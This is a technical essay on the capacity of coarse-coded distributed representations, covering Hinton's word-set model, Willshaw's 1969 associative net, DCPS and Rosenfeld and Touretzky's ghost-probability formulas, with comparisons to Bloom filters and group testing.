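Here p is the probability that two points fall in the same cell of the coarse grid. With cells 11 wide, the formula gives a threshold of 8 points in two dimensions and 8,192 in eight. These are two and four times the thresholds for coarse coding, respectively. Sullins considered this only a slight advantage. He suggested that the loss of information probably depends much more on how much a code reduces the number of units than on how it reduces them, and that the formula could also estimate the errors of coarse coding.

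The comparison understates the coarse-fine design's errors, because the formula counts an error only when two points fall in the same coarse cell. Points at (2, 3) and (7, 40) fall in different cells, so the formula counts them as correct. But columns 2 and 7 belong to the same stretch of the X axis, and the coarse cell that links this stretch to row 3 is as consistent with a point at (7, 3) as with the real one at (2, 3). If four points land at random on the plane, at least two of them share a stretch of one axis about two times in three. The design therefore confuses points much more often than Sullins calculated, and his figures are weak evidence that the choice of method hardly matters.

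### Limits with only one feature

Even when features are far apart, a network may not be able to use very large fields. The pattern for a feature has to affect other parts of the network, and Hinton and colleagues assume its effect is the sum of the effects of its active units. Similar patterns then tend to have similar effects.

In the network with fields of radius 0.05, dots 0.01 apart share about 87 per cent of their units, or roughly seven out of eight. A response unit can fire for one of these dots but not the other only if its connection from the one unit that differs determines whether it fires. That unit also responds to dots throughout a circle 0.1 wide, so other connections have to cancel its influence everywhere else. The response unit has only 1,000 weights, while the fields divide the square into about 31,000 regions, so it cannot produce most of the possible assignments of responses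 to regions, even though every region has its own pattern.

This is why Hinton required in 1981 that a feature's effects be close to the average of its neighbours' effects. Hinton and colleagues think this is nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. The scale at which it stops being true sets an upper limit on the size of the fields, no matter how few features are present. Converting the coarse pattern into activity in finely tuned units would solve the problem but require all the units that coarse coding saves.

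Uncertain measurements can make even a single point look like several nearby points. Sullins considered a point whose measurements scatter around its true position in a bell-shaped distribution, so that nearby fine cells also receive votes. He showed that no threshold turns on all the coarse cells that contain the true position and no others. Suppose that the scatter is much wider than a fine cell but much narrower than a coarse one. On a plane, a coarse cell with the true position in its corner then receives only about a quarter of the votes, while one that just misses the position on one side can receive nearly half. Sullins accepted some incorrect cells and averaged the positions in the resulting cluster. This works for one isolated point, but the average would be misleading if another point lay close enough to join the cluster.

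Hinton and colleagues also warned that representations tend to become coarser as they interact. For example, if first-layer units have fields of radius 0.05, and a second-layer unit responds whenever any first-layer unit centred within 0.05 of it is active, the second-layer unit responds to dots up to 0.1 away. A third layer built the same way would respond to dots up to 0.15 away. On a plane, doubling the radius quarters the number of dots that the spacing rule allows. Hinton and colleagues thought a network would probably need lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress others in the same group, to counteract this spread, but left the question to further research.

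## Representing more words than there are units

Hinton and colleagues extended coarse coding to words by letting each unit stand for a set of words instead of a zone of space. This raises the question of how many words a group of units can represent before the network starts to confuse them.

### Choosing the sets

A tiny language illustrates why the choice of sets matters. Its strings consist of W or L, then I or E, then G or F, and only WIG and LEG are words. A decision unit should fire only for these two words. Suppose each letter in each position has its own unit, so that the W unit stands for all strings beginning with W. Every string produces a different pattern, but no choice of weights works. WIG and LEG together contain the same letters as WEG and LIG, so the two pairs give the decision unit the same total input. The unit therefore cannot fire for both words and stay off for both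 non-words. The same problem kept the separate X and Y groups from responding to two chosen dots.

Units for pairs of letters solve the problem. One unit responds to WI, another to LE, and a third to a final G. If each has a weight of 1 and the decision unit's threshold is 1.5, WIG and LEG each give the decision unit an input of 2, while no other string gives it more than 1. The WI unit still responds to more than one string, WIG and WIF, so the code remains distributed. Hinton and colleagues thought it was hard to know in advance which combinations a task would need, and preferred to look for a learning procedure that could find them.

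One unit for each word would also work here and would take only two units. Hinton and colleagues needed a larger vocabulary to show that a distributed representation could use fewer units.

### From spelling to meaning

They chose the mapping from spelling to meaning because it seems to favour local codes. CAT and CAP are spelled almost alike but have unrelated meanings, whereas distributed patterns that share units tend to have similar effects. They reasoned that if a distributed code could handle an arbitrary mapping, it would certainly do well on one with regularities to exploit.

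Their model has three layers. Units in the bottom layer stand for letters in particular positions. Units in the top layer stand for elements of meaning, called sememes, and a word's meaning is a set of these. The middle layer contains word-set units, each of which turns on for any word in its set. A simple test on the spelling must determine whether a word belongs to a set, so a set can be "words ending in T" but not "words meaning nice".

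Each word-set unit has connections to every sememe that occurs in the meaning of any of its words. A sememe turns on only if it receives input from all the active word-set units. Suppose CAT turns on three of them:

- words beginning with C: CAT, COD, CUP
- words with A in the middle: CAT, HAM, MAP
- words ending in T: CAT, NUT, POT

The sememe "animal" correctly turns on because CAT is in all three sets. But "food" also turns on, because each set contains one of COD, HAM and NUT. If the first set contained CAR instead of COD, "food" would receive input from only two of the three units and stay off. The false points in Sullins's grids arose in the same way, when three real points each supplied one of the votes for an empty cell.

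### The chance of a false sememe

The model always activates a word's correct sememes, so its only errors are activating sememes that don't belong to the word. The frequency of these errors depends on the number of word-set units each word turns on (u), the number of words in each unit's set (w), and the proportion of word meanings that include any given sememe (p).

Take a sememe that is not part of the correct word's meaning. Each of the other w − 1 words in an active set lacks it with probability 1 − p, so they all lack it with probability (1 − p)^(w−1). Otherwise the unit for that set supplies input to the sememe. All u active units must do so for the sememe to turn on, which gives the probability of a false sememe:

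f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u.

If each set contains a single word, w is 1 and f is zero, as it should be for a local code.

With F words and N word-set units, the total number of memberships is F·u counting by word and N·w counting by unit. These totals are equal, so F/N = w/u, and the network represents more words than it has word-set units whenever w is greater than u.

The table gives the probability of a false sememe for some of the combinations that Hinton and colleagues considered.

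| Words per unit (w/u) | p = 0.01, u = 10 | p = 0.01, u = 100 | p = 0.1, u = 10 | p = 0.1, u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.0074 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.23 | above 0.999 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.16 | 0.85 | above 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.0024 | 0.97 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

If there are 1,000 sememes and p is 0.01, an average word has 10 of them and lacks 990. When each word activates 100 units and there are twice as many words as units, only about one word in 2,000 acquires a false sememe. With four times as many words as units, a typical word acquires about 160 false sememes, far more than its 10 correct ones.

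The network can represent more than four words per unit. With 10 active units instead of 100, the error rate at that ratio is only about one in 80,000. A false sememe appears only if every active unit supplies input to it, so activating more units makes errors less likely if nothing else changes. But if the ratio w/u stays the same, each unit must also serve more words. A unit that serves 400 words supplies input to about 98 per cent of the sememes and so rules out hardly any, while one that serves 40 supplies input to about a third. For a given ratio, errors are rarest when each unit supplies input to about half the sememes. When p is 0.01, this requires about 70 words per unit's set, and 10 active units then give a ratio of seven words per unit with a false-sememe rate of 0.001.

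When p is 0.1, the advantage disappears. With two words per unit, the lowest error rate is about 0.07, reached with three active units and six words per set. Out of 1,000 sememes, a word would then have about 100 correct ones and 62 false ones. Even with one word per unit, no distributed code gets the rate below about 0.005, whereas a local code with the same number of units makes no errors. Hinton and colleagues were therefore right to restrict their claim to word meanings that contain only a small fraction of the sememes.

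The distributed code saves units, but it does not always save connections. With seven words per unit, each unit has working connections to about 500 sememes, or about 70 per word, whereas a local code needs only 10 per word. However, a network that must be ready to learn any meaning needs a possible connection from every middle unit to every sememe. By that count the distributed code needs fewer connections, about 140 per word against 1,000 for the local code.

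### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the other words in each active set as a fresh random sample, which is reasonable only if each set is a small part of the vocabulary. In a network with 200 word-set units and 400 words, where each word turns on 100 units, each set contains half the vocabulary. For p = 0.01, the formula gives a false-sememe rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. But by chance, some sememes belong to seven or eight words instead of the average four, and almost every set includes at least one of those words. Allowing for this raises the rate to about 0.09. With 50,000 units and 100,000 words, the ratio w/u is still 2, but the formula is correct to within a factor of two, so the ratio alone is not enough to tell whether a small network will work.

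The model also requires every relevant connection to exist. If one were missing, a correct sememe would receive input from only u − 1 units and fail to turn on. Hinton and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold and adding word-set units to offset the extra false sememes this would cause. Alternatively, each word-set unit could veto the sememes that none of its words contain. Losing one veto would then matter little as long as others remained.

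Two other simplifications make the model perform worse than it needs to. It has no learning procedure to adjust the weights that cause the most errors, and its sememes do not affect each other. If sememes were connected, a familiar meaning could become a stable pattern that suppresses sememes that are not part of it. Such connections could also explain how one spelling, such as BANK, can produce either of two meanings. The word-set units supply input for both meanings, and once context favours one, its sememes suppress the other's.

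### A network that learned 20 words

Hinton and colleagues tested these two mechanisms in a simulation with 30 spelling units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units. The spelling units formed three groups of ten, one for each position in a three-letter word. Each word's meaning was a random set of sememes, each included with a probability of 0.2. The network learned 20 words with the learning procedure for Boltzmann machines, whose units turn on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. After long training, it produced exactly the right sememes 99.9 per cent of the time.

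With meanings this dense, the simple model would do much worse. If u and w were both 5, the formula would give each absent sememe a 7 per cent chance of turning on, and only about one word in six would activate no false sememes. Learned weights and connections between sememes evidently help a great deal.

However, the simulation does not test the claim that a network can represent more words than it has units. It had 20 words and 20 word-set units, so a local code could have given each word its own unit. Hinton and colleagues support that claim only with the formula.

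The simulation is better evidence about damage. Removing one word-set unit usually caused a few more errors on several words. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network got the meaning wrong 140 times. In a local code with one unit per word, removing a unit would lose one word completely, which would cause about 500 errors if the tests covered the words equally.

In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word. Chance could hardly explain this, since 30 sememes can form more than a billion patterns and the network had learned only 20 of them. Hinton and colleagues attribute these errors to the connections between sememes, which can turn an incomplete pattern into the wrong learned one. They compare the errors to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, in which someone shown PEACH may say APRICOT. The resemblance is suggestive, but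 the network's meanings were random, so the experiment could not show whether related words replace each other more often than unrelated ones.

In another test, Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection of the word-set units, which reduced performance from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. The network then relearned much faster than it had originally learned from the same level of performance. Retraining it on most of the words also improved its performance on the few left out, even though their meanings were unrelated. All the words share the same weights, so correcting the weights for some words removes noise that affects the rest. cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading* describes a more recent network of the same size. After half its weights were set to zero, retraining it on 18 of its 20 words partly restored its accuracy on the other two.

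### The associative memory of 1969

The upper two layers of the word-set model closely resemble a much earlier design from *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969). Willshaw and colleagues wanted to reproduce, without optics, some useful properties of holograms, which can store several images across the same photographic plate. Hinton and colleagues cite a later review by Willshaw among earlier analyses of models like theirs.

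The 1969 "associative net" has a set of input lines crossing a set of output lines, with a switch, initially off, at each crossing. To store a pair of patterns, the network activates the input lines of one and the output lines of the other, and turns on every switch where two active lines cross. A switch that is already on stays on. To recall the second pattern, the network activates the input lines of the first, and an output line fires only if it receives a pulse from every active input line.

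In a small example, Willshaw and colleagues store four pairs of patterns in a net with eight input lines and eight output lines. Each pattern has three active lines, and storing the pairs turns on 32 of the 64 switches. Three of the four input patterns recall their partners perfectly. The fourth, input lines 1, 2 and 3, should recall output lines 4, 6 and 7 but also turns on output line 3, because other pairs had turned on all three switches between those input lines and output line 3. One pair had turned on the switch from input line 2, and another had turned on the switches from input lines 1 and 3. The sememe "food" turned on for CAT in the same way.

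To find the capacity, suppose there are N lines in each direction, each pattern has M active lines, and the net has stored R random pairs. Each pair turns on M² of the N² switches, some of which are already on, so the proportion of switches that are on is

s = 1 − exp(−RM²/N²).

An output line that should stay off receives all M pulses with probability sᴹ. Willshaw and colleagues, who write p for s, set the limit at about one false line per recalled pattern, or N·sᴹ = 1. At that limit, the stored output patterns hold the most information in total when s is one half, which requires M = log₂N. The net then holds about 0.69 bits per switch, compared with one bit per switch in an ordinary computer memory, where each location holds a single item.

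The word-set model works best under the same condition. Its word-set units act as the input lines and its sememes as the output lines, so a unit that supplies input to half the sememes has half its switches on. The formula for f is also essentially sᴹ, with u in place of M.

### Why the patterns must be sparse

With a million lines in each direction, M is 20, and the net can store about 1.7 billion pairs. That is roughly 1,700 pairs per input line, compared with seven words per unit in the earlier example. The difference comes from sparsity, since each pattern activates only 0.002 per cent of the lines.

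If each pattern activated 1,000 lines instead, still only 0.1 per cent, the limit of one false line would allow about 4.3 million pairs. That is some 400 times fewer, because denser patterns turn on more switches per pair and the net fills up sooner. Each pattern would carry more information, but the total information stored would still fall to about a twelfth.

The 0.69 figure applies only to very large nets. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971), a thesis that reprints the original papers, gives the calculated efficiency of a net with 1,024 lines in each direction as about three quarters of that limit. Recall also degrades quickly once a net exceeds its capacity. In a net with a million lines and a third more pairs than its capacity, about 60 per cent of the switches would be on, and each recalled pattern would have about 37 false lines and 20 correct ones.

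Resistance to damage also reduces capacity. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins calculated how a net with a million lines in each direction could recall patterns accurately after losing switches at random. For the net to tolerate losing a tenth of the switches that were on, each pattern needed 31 active lines, and the number of pairs it could store fell to about 370 million. Tolerating the loss of half required 84 active lines per pattern and reduced the number of pairs to 39 million. The same figures apply if the switches are intact but part of the input pattern is missing.

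Changing the recall rule can recover some of this loss. Graham and Willshaw (1997), in *Capacity and information efficiency of the associative net*, calculated the performance of methods that fire the most strongly driven output lines rather than every line that reaches a fixed threshold. Two methods designed for missing connections or noisy inputs gave significantly greater capacity under those conditions.

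### Stored in connections or held in activity

In the associative net, F is clearly much larger than N, but the net stores its billion pairs of patterns in a trillion switches, and its lines represent one pair at a time. The word-set model likewise stores information about its vocabulary in its connections, while its active units represent only the current word.

A full associative net could not reliably recall the outputs for two input patterns activated at once. With a million lines in each direction, the two patterns would activate about 40 input lines. Half the switches are on, so an unrelated output line would receive about 20 pulses, which is the threshold for a single pattern, and more than half of all the output lines would fire. Raising the threshold to 30 would still let through about 1,100 false lines while losing nearly half of the 40 correct ones. One therefore cannot infer from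 the number of pairs such a net can store how many symbols the same units could hold active at once, which is what the memories that Rosenfeld and Touretzky studied must do.

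## Coarse-coded symbol memories and their measured capacity

Touretzky and Hinton (1988), in *A Distributed Connectionist Production System*, describe a network that keeps several symbols active at once in the same group of units. The network, DCPS, runs a production system, a program made of if-then rules that act on a working memory of facts. Each fact is a triple of letters from a 25-letter alphabet, such as (F A B). If (F A B) and (F C D) are both in memory, one sample rule adds (G A B) and (P D Q) and deletes (F C D).

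### A working memory for 15,625 triples

There are 25³ = 15,625 possible triples, so a local code would need 15,625 units. The working memory of DCPS has 2,000. Each unit has three randomly chosen lists of six letters, one for each position in a triple. It responds to any triple whose letters are all in the corresponding lists, so its receptive field contains 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples. The probability that a triple falls in a particular unit's field is (6/25)³, or about 1.4 per cent, so each triple turns on about 28 units.

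The memory usually holds about six triples. *Symbols Among the Neurons*, a shorter account by Touretzky and Hinton from 1985, reports that this load activates 0.04 per cent of the units in a local code and about 7.5 per cent in theirs. The formula for busy units then gives about 0.005 bits per unit for the local code and 0.4 for theirs. But the overlap makes their units partly redundant, and Touretzky and Hinton put the real figure at about 0.04 bits. This is eight times the figure for the local code, as expected, because their memory stores the same six triples in an eighth as many units.

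The rest of the network has to pick individual triples out of this mixture. DCPS uses two more groups of 2,000 units for this, called clause spaces, which each receive a copy of the working memory's activity. The units in a clause space inhibit each other just strongly enough that about 28 can stay on, which is enough for one triple. The parts of the network that represent the rules influence which triple is selected. This competition implements the lateral inhibition that Hinton and colleagues had proposed in 1986.

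This competition is fair only if all triples have patterns of similar size. Otherwise, a 40-unit pattern that was 60 per cent active would look stronger than a 19-unit pattern that was fully active. With random letter lists, patterns of 20 or 36 units were common. Touretzky and Hinton therefore swapped letters between units, keeping each swap that left the sizes at least as even as before, until the standard deviation had fallen from 4.9 units to 1.5.

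They tuned the memory largely by trial and error. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1987) modeled the capacity of such memories mathematically in *Four Capacity Models for Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories* and extended the analysis the following year.

### Ghosts

Their general model has N two-state units and F symbols, and each symbol has a pattern, the set of units it turns on. To store a symbol, the network turns on all the units in its pattern. To check whether a symbol is present, it looks at whether all those units are on. (Rosenfeld and Touretzky write α for F and k for K.)

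Suppose there are six units, and the patterns of four symbols are W = {1, 2, 3}, X = {3, 4, 5}, Y = {2, 3, 4} and Z = {1, 4, 6}. Storing W and X turns on units 1 to 5. Unit 6 is off, so Z is absent. But all three units of Y are on, so Y is a ghost: it appears to be stored even though it was not.

One cannot tell from the units whether Y is a ghost, because storing Y as well would not change them. Rosenfeld and Touretzky note that whether a symbol is a ghost depends on the history of the memory as well as its present state. If every symbol that appears to be present has a unit that none of the others uses, there are no ghosts.

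As more symbols enter the memory, more units are on and ghosts become more likely. P is the probability that at least one absent symbol is a ghost. The memory's capacity is the largest K that keeps P at or below a chosen limit, such as 0.01. If the limit is zero, the capacity is guaranteed. In a local code, P is always zero and the capacity is N.

### The capacity of random patterns

The easiest case to calculate is one that Rosenfeld and Touretzky call random receptors. Each unit joins each symbol's pattern with the same probability q, independently of everything else. (They write s for q.)

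After the network has stored K symbols, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − q)ᴷ. An absent symbol escapes being a ghost if at least one unit belongs to its pattern and is off. Any particular unit does both with probability q(1 − q)ᴷ. The symbol is a ghost only if none of the N units does, which has probability

(1 − q(1 − q)ᴷ)ᴺ.

As long as ghosts are rare and K is much smaller than F, P is about F times this number.

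The choice of q is a compromise. If q is small, each pattern has few units, and other symbols can easily cover them all. If q is large, each stored symbol turns on so many units that few are left off. The best value is the one that maximizes q(1 − q)ᴷ, which calculus gives as q = 1/(K + 1). The maximum is then about 1/(eK), where e is 2.718, and the result is

F ≈ P · e^(N/(eK)), or equivalently K ≈ N/(e · ln(F/P)).

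For a memory with the dimensions of DCPS, N is 2,000 and F is 15,625. If P is 0.01, ln(F/P) is 14.3 and the capacity is about 51 symbols. At that load the best patterns have about 38 units each, and about 63 per cent of the units are on.

The number of symbols F appears only inside a logarithm, so it has little effect on capacity. Ten times as many symbols would reduce the capacity from 51 to about 44. Halving the number of symbols present at once squares the ratio F/P, so the same 2,000 units could represent about 24 billion different symbols if no more than about 25 were ever present together.

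### Patterns of equal size

Random receptors produce patterns of varying size, and this is wasteful. Rosenfeld and Touretzky observe that an unusually small pattern easily becomes a ghost, while an unusually large one easily creates ghosts. They therefore also considered random patterns that all have the same size, M. (They write L for M.)

They had no simple formula for this case. They calculated the probabilities numerically for memories of 70 to 1,000 units, confirmed them on memories they had constructed, and fitted a curve to the results. With the best pattern size, it is

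F ≈ 0.0086 · e^(0.468N/K) for P = 0.01.

For P = 0.001 the exponent is 0.473N/K. In both cases the number multiplying the exponential is close to P, so the formula has the same form as the one for random receptors, but with about 0.47 in the exponent instead of 1/e (0.368).

A short calculation explains the number. If s is the proportion of units that are on after K symbols, an absent symbol is a ghost with probability of about sᴹ, as in the associative net of 1969. Since each stored symbol turns on M units, s is about 1 − e^(−KM/N). Eliminating M gives

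probability of a ghost ≈ e^(−(N/K) · ln s · ln(1 − s)).

This is smallest when s is one half, where the coefficient of N/K is (ln 2)², or 0.48. The fitted values of 0.468 and 0.473 are slightly below this limit, as expected for memories of moderate size.

Programmers already used this scheme, which Burton Bloom had described in 1970 as a compact way to check whether an item belongs to a set. In a Bloom filter, several hash functions assign each item a few positions in a row of bits. Adding an item sets its bits to 1, and an item counts as a member if all its bits are 1. The filter occasionally gives false positives, which correspond to ghosts, but an item in the set always passes the test. The only difference in the patterns is that some are slightly smaller than others, because two hash functions may pick the same position. Rosenfeld and Touretzky do not cite Bloom and seem to have found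 the result independently.

Users of Bloom filters usually care about the chance of error for one query, whereas P is the chance of an error anywhere among the F symbols. If a 1 per cent chance of error were allowed for each absent symbol, a network with 2,000 units could store about 208 symbols instead of 65, but about 150 of the 15,625 symbols would then be ghosts at any one time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many symbols the rest of the network reads.

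### Group testing and better ways of reading

The same mathematics applies to group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture. The test is positive if anyone in the pool is infected. Pools correspond to units, people to symbols, and infected people to stored symbols. A simple method called COMP clears everyone who appears in a negative pool and treats the rest as infected, which is the same rule used to read a symbol memory.

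*Improved group testing rates with constant column weight designs* (2016) shows that, in the notation used here, COMP needs e · K · ln F tests if people join pools at random, and K · log₂F / ln 2 if each person joins the same number of pools. These are the formulas for random receptors and equal-sized patterns, with exponents of 1/e and (ln 2)². According to *Performance of group testing algorithms with near-constant tests-per-item* (2016), putting each person in the same number of pools saves 23.4 per cent of the tests, and about half the tests are then positive.

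These results show that the saving persists in memories of any size, whereas Rosenfeld and Touretzky thought that the law of large numbers would make the two kinds of random pattern equivalent in very large ones. The best average pattern size for random receptors is about e · ln(F/P), which depends only on F and P. If the numbers of units and stored symbols grow in proportion, patterns therefore stay at about 38 units, give or take six, and the unusually small ones still cause ghosts.

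Research on group testing also shows how much the reading rule affects the number of units needed. In the six-unit example, unit 6 is off, so Z is absent and only W could have turned on unit 1. Only X could have turned on unit 5. W and X must therefore be present, and together they account for every active unit, so there is no reason to suppose that Y is present too. This method can work with fewer units than checking each pattern separately. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey, reports that putting each item in the same number of pools, combined with the best possible reading method, achieves the highest rate of any design that fixes all the pools in advance.

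With 15,625 symbols, no method can give every set of K symbols its own state of the 2,000 units if K exceeds about 275. Equal-sized patterns with the simple rule store about 65 symbols. The simple rule is practical because each symbol needs only one detector, connected to the units in its pattern, and all the detectors can work at the same time.

### Memories that never produce ghosts

Rosenfeld and Touretzky examined two schemes with a guaranteed capacity. One limits the overlap between patterns. If no two patterns of size M share more than m units, K stored symbols can cover at most Km units of any other symbol's pattern, so there are no ghosts as long as Km is less than M.

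Such a limit also restricts the number of symbols. No set of m + 1 units can belong to two different patterns, so the number of these sets in the whole memory, divided by the number in each pattern, is an upper bound on F. Rosenfeld and Touretzky searched numerically for the pattern size that makes the bound largest, for memories with fewer than 1,000 units and fewer than 50 stored symbols, and obtained

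F < e^(0.367N/K).

A search program found sets of patterns with 80 to 90 per cent as many symbols as the bound allowed, but only for a few small cases. A case with 200 units, five stored symbols and overlaps of at most one unit took several minutes on a Lisp computer of the time.

The other scheme, partitioned binary coding, divides the units into K slots, each holding up to one symbol. Half of each slot holds the symbol's binary number, and the other half holds its complement, with every digit flipped. Without the complement, storing 10110 would also turn on every unit of 10010 and 10100. This gives F = 2^(N/(2K)), or e^(0.347N/K). Rosenfeld and Touretzky offered the scheme only as a reference point, since it is not really distributed. A symbol has a different pattern in each slot, so the network must check every slot to find it.

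The table applies the four formulas to a memory with the dimensions of DCPS.

| Scheme | Number of symbols (F) | Capacity for N = 2,000, F = 15,625 |
|---|---|---|
| Random receptors | P · e^(0.368N/K) | 51 at P = 0.01 |
| Random patterns of equal size | 0.0086 · e^(0.468N/K) at P = 0.01 | 65 at P = 0.01 |
| Limited overlap | less than e^(0.367N/K) | at most 76, guaranteed |
| Binary slots | e^(0.347N/K) | 71, guaranteed |

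The binary slots have the smallest exponent, yet they hold more symbols than either random scheme and never produce a ghost. The random schemes lose more from the factor of about P in front of the exponential than they gain from a larger exponent. At this size, the argument for distributed patterns therefore has to rest on the convenience of giving each symbol a single pattern that the rest of the network can recognize without a search, rather than on the number of units alone.

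The figure of 76 for limited overlap is far too optimistic. The bound is highest when each pattern contains 37 per cent of the units, or about 736 out of 2,000. Two such patterns would share about 271 units on average, but to guarantee 76 symbols they could share only nine. A large collection of patterns cannot have an average overlap much below M²/N, and the guarantee requires overlaps smaller than M/K, so M cannot be much more than N/K. The permitted overlap is then at most about N/K². If that is less than 1, no two patterns can share any units, and the memory can represent no more symbols than a local code.

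For 2,000 units and 15,625 symbols, this argument and Rosenfeld and Touretzky's bound together limit the guaranteed capacity to 31. A simple algebraic construction comes fairly close without any search. It arranges 1,849 units in a 43 by 43 square, with rows and columns numbered from 0 to 42, and assigns each symbol three numbers a, b and c in the same range. In each column x, the symbol's pattern contains the unit in row a + bx + cx², modulo 43. Two different quadratics agree in at most two columns, so any 21 stored symbols cover at most 42 of the 43 units in another symbol's pattern. This memory can represent 79,507 symbols and guarantees a capacity of 21.

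Rosenfeld and Touretzky recognized that finding ghost-free patterns was a known problem in coding theory, where such sets of patterns are called superimposed or cover-free codes. The general bounds for these codes, which also apply to patterns of unequal size, lead to the same conclusion as the overlap argument: when F is much larger than K², N must grow at least in proportion to K² · log F / log K. Doubling a guaranteed capacity therefore takes nearly four times as many units.

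### How capacity grows with the number of units

Rosenfeld and Touretzky concluded from their formulas that if F and P stay the same, capacity is proportional to the number of units, N, so storing twice as many symbols requires doubling N. They expected this rule to hold for all reasonably efficient schemes and suggested that a memory that scales less well is probably badly designed.

The rule holds for random patterns with a small chance of error, and for binary slots. It fails for guaranteed capacity when each symbol has a single fixed pattern, however good the design. With 2,000 units, accepting a 1 per cent chance of a ghost raises the capacity from at most 31, under limited overlap, to about 65. Guaranteed capacity is lower because it has to cover the worst possible combination of K symbols, and a random combination is very unlikely to be that bad.

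Since F and P appear only as a ratio, halving the number of possible symbols halves the chance of a ghost. Reducing the number stored at once is much more effective. If a random-receptor memory of this size is designed to hold 46 symbols instead of 51, P falls to about a fifth of its former value. In compressed sensing, a later theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the number of measurements needed depends in a similar way on the number of items present and the logarithm of the number possible.

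### When a local code needs fewer units

The formula for random receptors shows how sparse the symbols must be for coarse coding to save units. A local code needs F units whatever the load, while random receptors need e · K · ln(F/P). The local code is therefore smaller when the density satisfies

K/F > 1/(e · ln(F/P)).

For 15,625 symbols and P = 0.01, the crossover is at a density of about 2.6 per cent, or 403 symbols. With patterns of equal size, it is at about 3.3 per cent. The crossover density changes slowly with the size of the symbol set. For random receptors, it falls from about 3.2 per cent with a thousand symbols to about 2.0 per cent with a million.

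Hinton and colleagues expected coarse coding to do only harm at a density of one half, which is roughly twenty times higher than these crossovers. DCPS is well below the crossover, since even 48 triples are 0.3 per cent of the total.

The crossover depends on how the symbols are read and is not a fundamental limit on distributed codes. Specifying which 403 of 15,625 symbols are present takes about 2,700 bits, so an ideal code would need only about that many two-state units, whereas random receptors need 15,625. The extra units allow each symbol to be read separately and almost without error. If the network accepted a 1 per cent chance of error for each absent symbol, the crossover for equal-sized patterns would rise to about 10 per cent.

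### One large memory or two small ones

Units in a coarse code are a shared resource, so one large memory might be more efficient than two small ones. Rosenfeld and Touretzky tested this in two situations, using random receptors, and got results that seem to conflict.

They compared two separate memories, each with its own F symbols and a capacity of K, with a single memory that represents all 2F symbols and holds 2K of them. By their formula, the single memory needs about 3.77K more units than the two separate memories together. They attributed the extra units to the single memory's greater flexibility, since it can hold more than K symbols from one set if it holds fewer from the other.

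The merged memory is more flexible, but it needs more units only because it is held to a stricter limit on ghosts. Rosenfeld and Touretzky allowed each small memory a ghost probability of P, so the chance of a ghost in at least one of them is nearly 2P, while they allowed the merged memory only P. If each small memory is held to P/2, the pair needs 2 · e · K · ln(2F/P) units, exactly as many as the merged memory, so the added flexibility requires no extra units.

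They then compared a single memory with one split into two halves, each responsible for half the symbols. For 2,000 symbols and a ghost probability of 0.001, the single memory needed 25 to 50 per cent fewer units over the range of small capacities they plotted. The split memory needs more units because the symbols present often divide unevenly between the halves. If four symbols are present, all four belong to the same half one time in eight, so each half needs room for more than two.

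If the symbols always divided evenly, the formula would give the same total for one memory or two. The advantage of a single memory should therefore shrink as capacity grows. With 100 symbols present, each half would usually hold between 40 and 60, which is proportionally a much smaller imbalance than with four. Pooling all the units is the safest choice when the designer doesn't know which symbols occur together. Rosenfeld and Touretzky add that a designer who does know can build a more efficient memory.

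### The test on DCPS

The patterns in DCPS are not fully random, because each unit's field is built from three lists of letters. DCPS needs this structure so that another part of the network can break triples into letters. Rosenfeld and Touretzky expected the structure to reduce capacity somewhat, and measured by how much.

In each of 10,000 trials, they stored randomly chosen triples until a ghost appeared. The probability of a ghost reached 1 per cent at 48 triples. By then a ghost had appeared in about 100 trials, enough to determine the capacity to within a symbol or two. The formula for random receptors predicts 51 triples, and they concluded that the structure reduces capacity only slightly.

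The close agreement is partly a coincidence. The prediction of 51 assumes the best pattern size, about 38 units, but patterns in DCPS have about 28. With the actual size, the same formula gives 48, which equals the measured capacity and would suggest that the structure does not reduce capacity.

But the right comparison is with equal-sized patterns, not random receptors, because Touretzky and Hinton took care to make the patterns nearly equal in size. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's formula for equal-sized patterns predicts a capacity of about 65, as does a direct calculation with patterns of 28 units. By this standard, the structure reduces capacity by about a quarter. The formula for random receptors happens to give the right answer because the uneven sizes it assumes reduce capacity about as much as the letter lists in DCPS do.

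The letter lists produce more ghosts because they concentrate the overlap on similar triples. Two unstructured patterns of 28 units in 2,000 share about 0.4 units on average. In DCPS, triples with no letter in common share about 0.25 units, while triples that differ in one letter share nearly six. A triple that resembles several stored ones therefore has a good chance of becoming a ghost. A rough calculation that includes these overlaps gives a P of a little over 1 per cent for 48 stored triples, close to the measured value. It also implies that most ghosts share two letters with at least two stored triples.

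The effect is much larger when the stored triples resemble one another. Touretzky and Hinton measured the average share of units that were on for the strongest triple not in memory. This share was 60 per cent with ten random triples stored, 55 per cent with ten triples that had no letters in common, and 100 per cent with ten triples that shared their first two letters, such as (F A A), (F A B) and (F A C). In the last case there was nearly always a ghost, so the capacity of 48 applies only to random triples. The active units may leave it unclear whether (F A P) is present but still rule out (G S Q), much as a coarse code for positions confuses points only in a crowded region.

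Structured overlap can be useful when similar symbols should have similar effects. Rosenfeld and Touretzky give the example of Rumelhart and McClelland's model of how children learn English past tenses. The model represents a word by its speech sounds, each together with its two neighbours, and uses 460 units for 45,325 possible combinations. Similar sounds share units, so the model could apply what it had learned to verbs it had not been trained on. DCPS does not use the similarity between triples, so the overlap there is only a disadvantage.

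The test also counted a triple as present only if all its units were on. This strict rule works if the network only adds triples, but DCPS also deletes them by turning off their units, some of which may belong to triples that should remain. Under the strict rule, a triple that lost even one unit would count as absent. Touretzky and Hinton found that a stored triple had on average 76 per cent of its units left after 24 random deletions, and only 28 per cent after five deletions of very similar triples.

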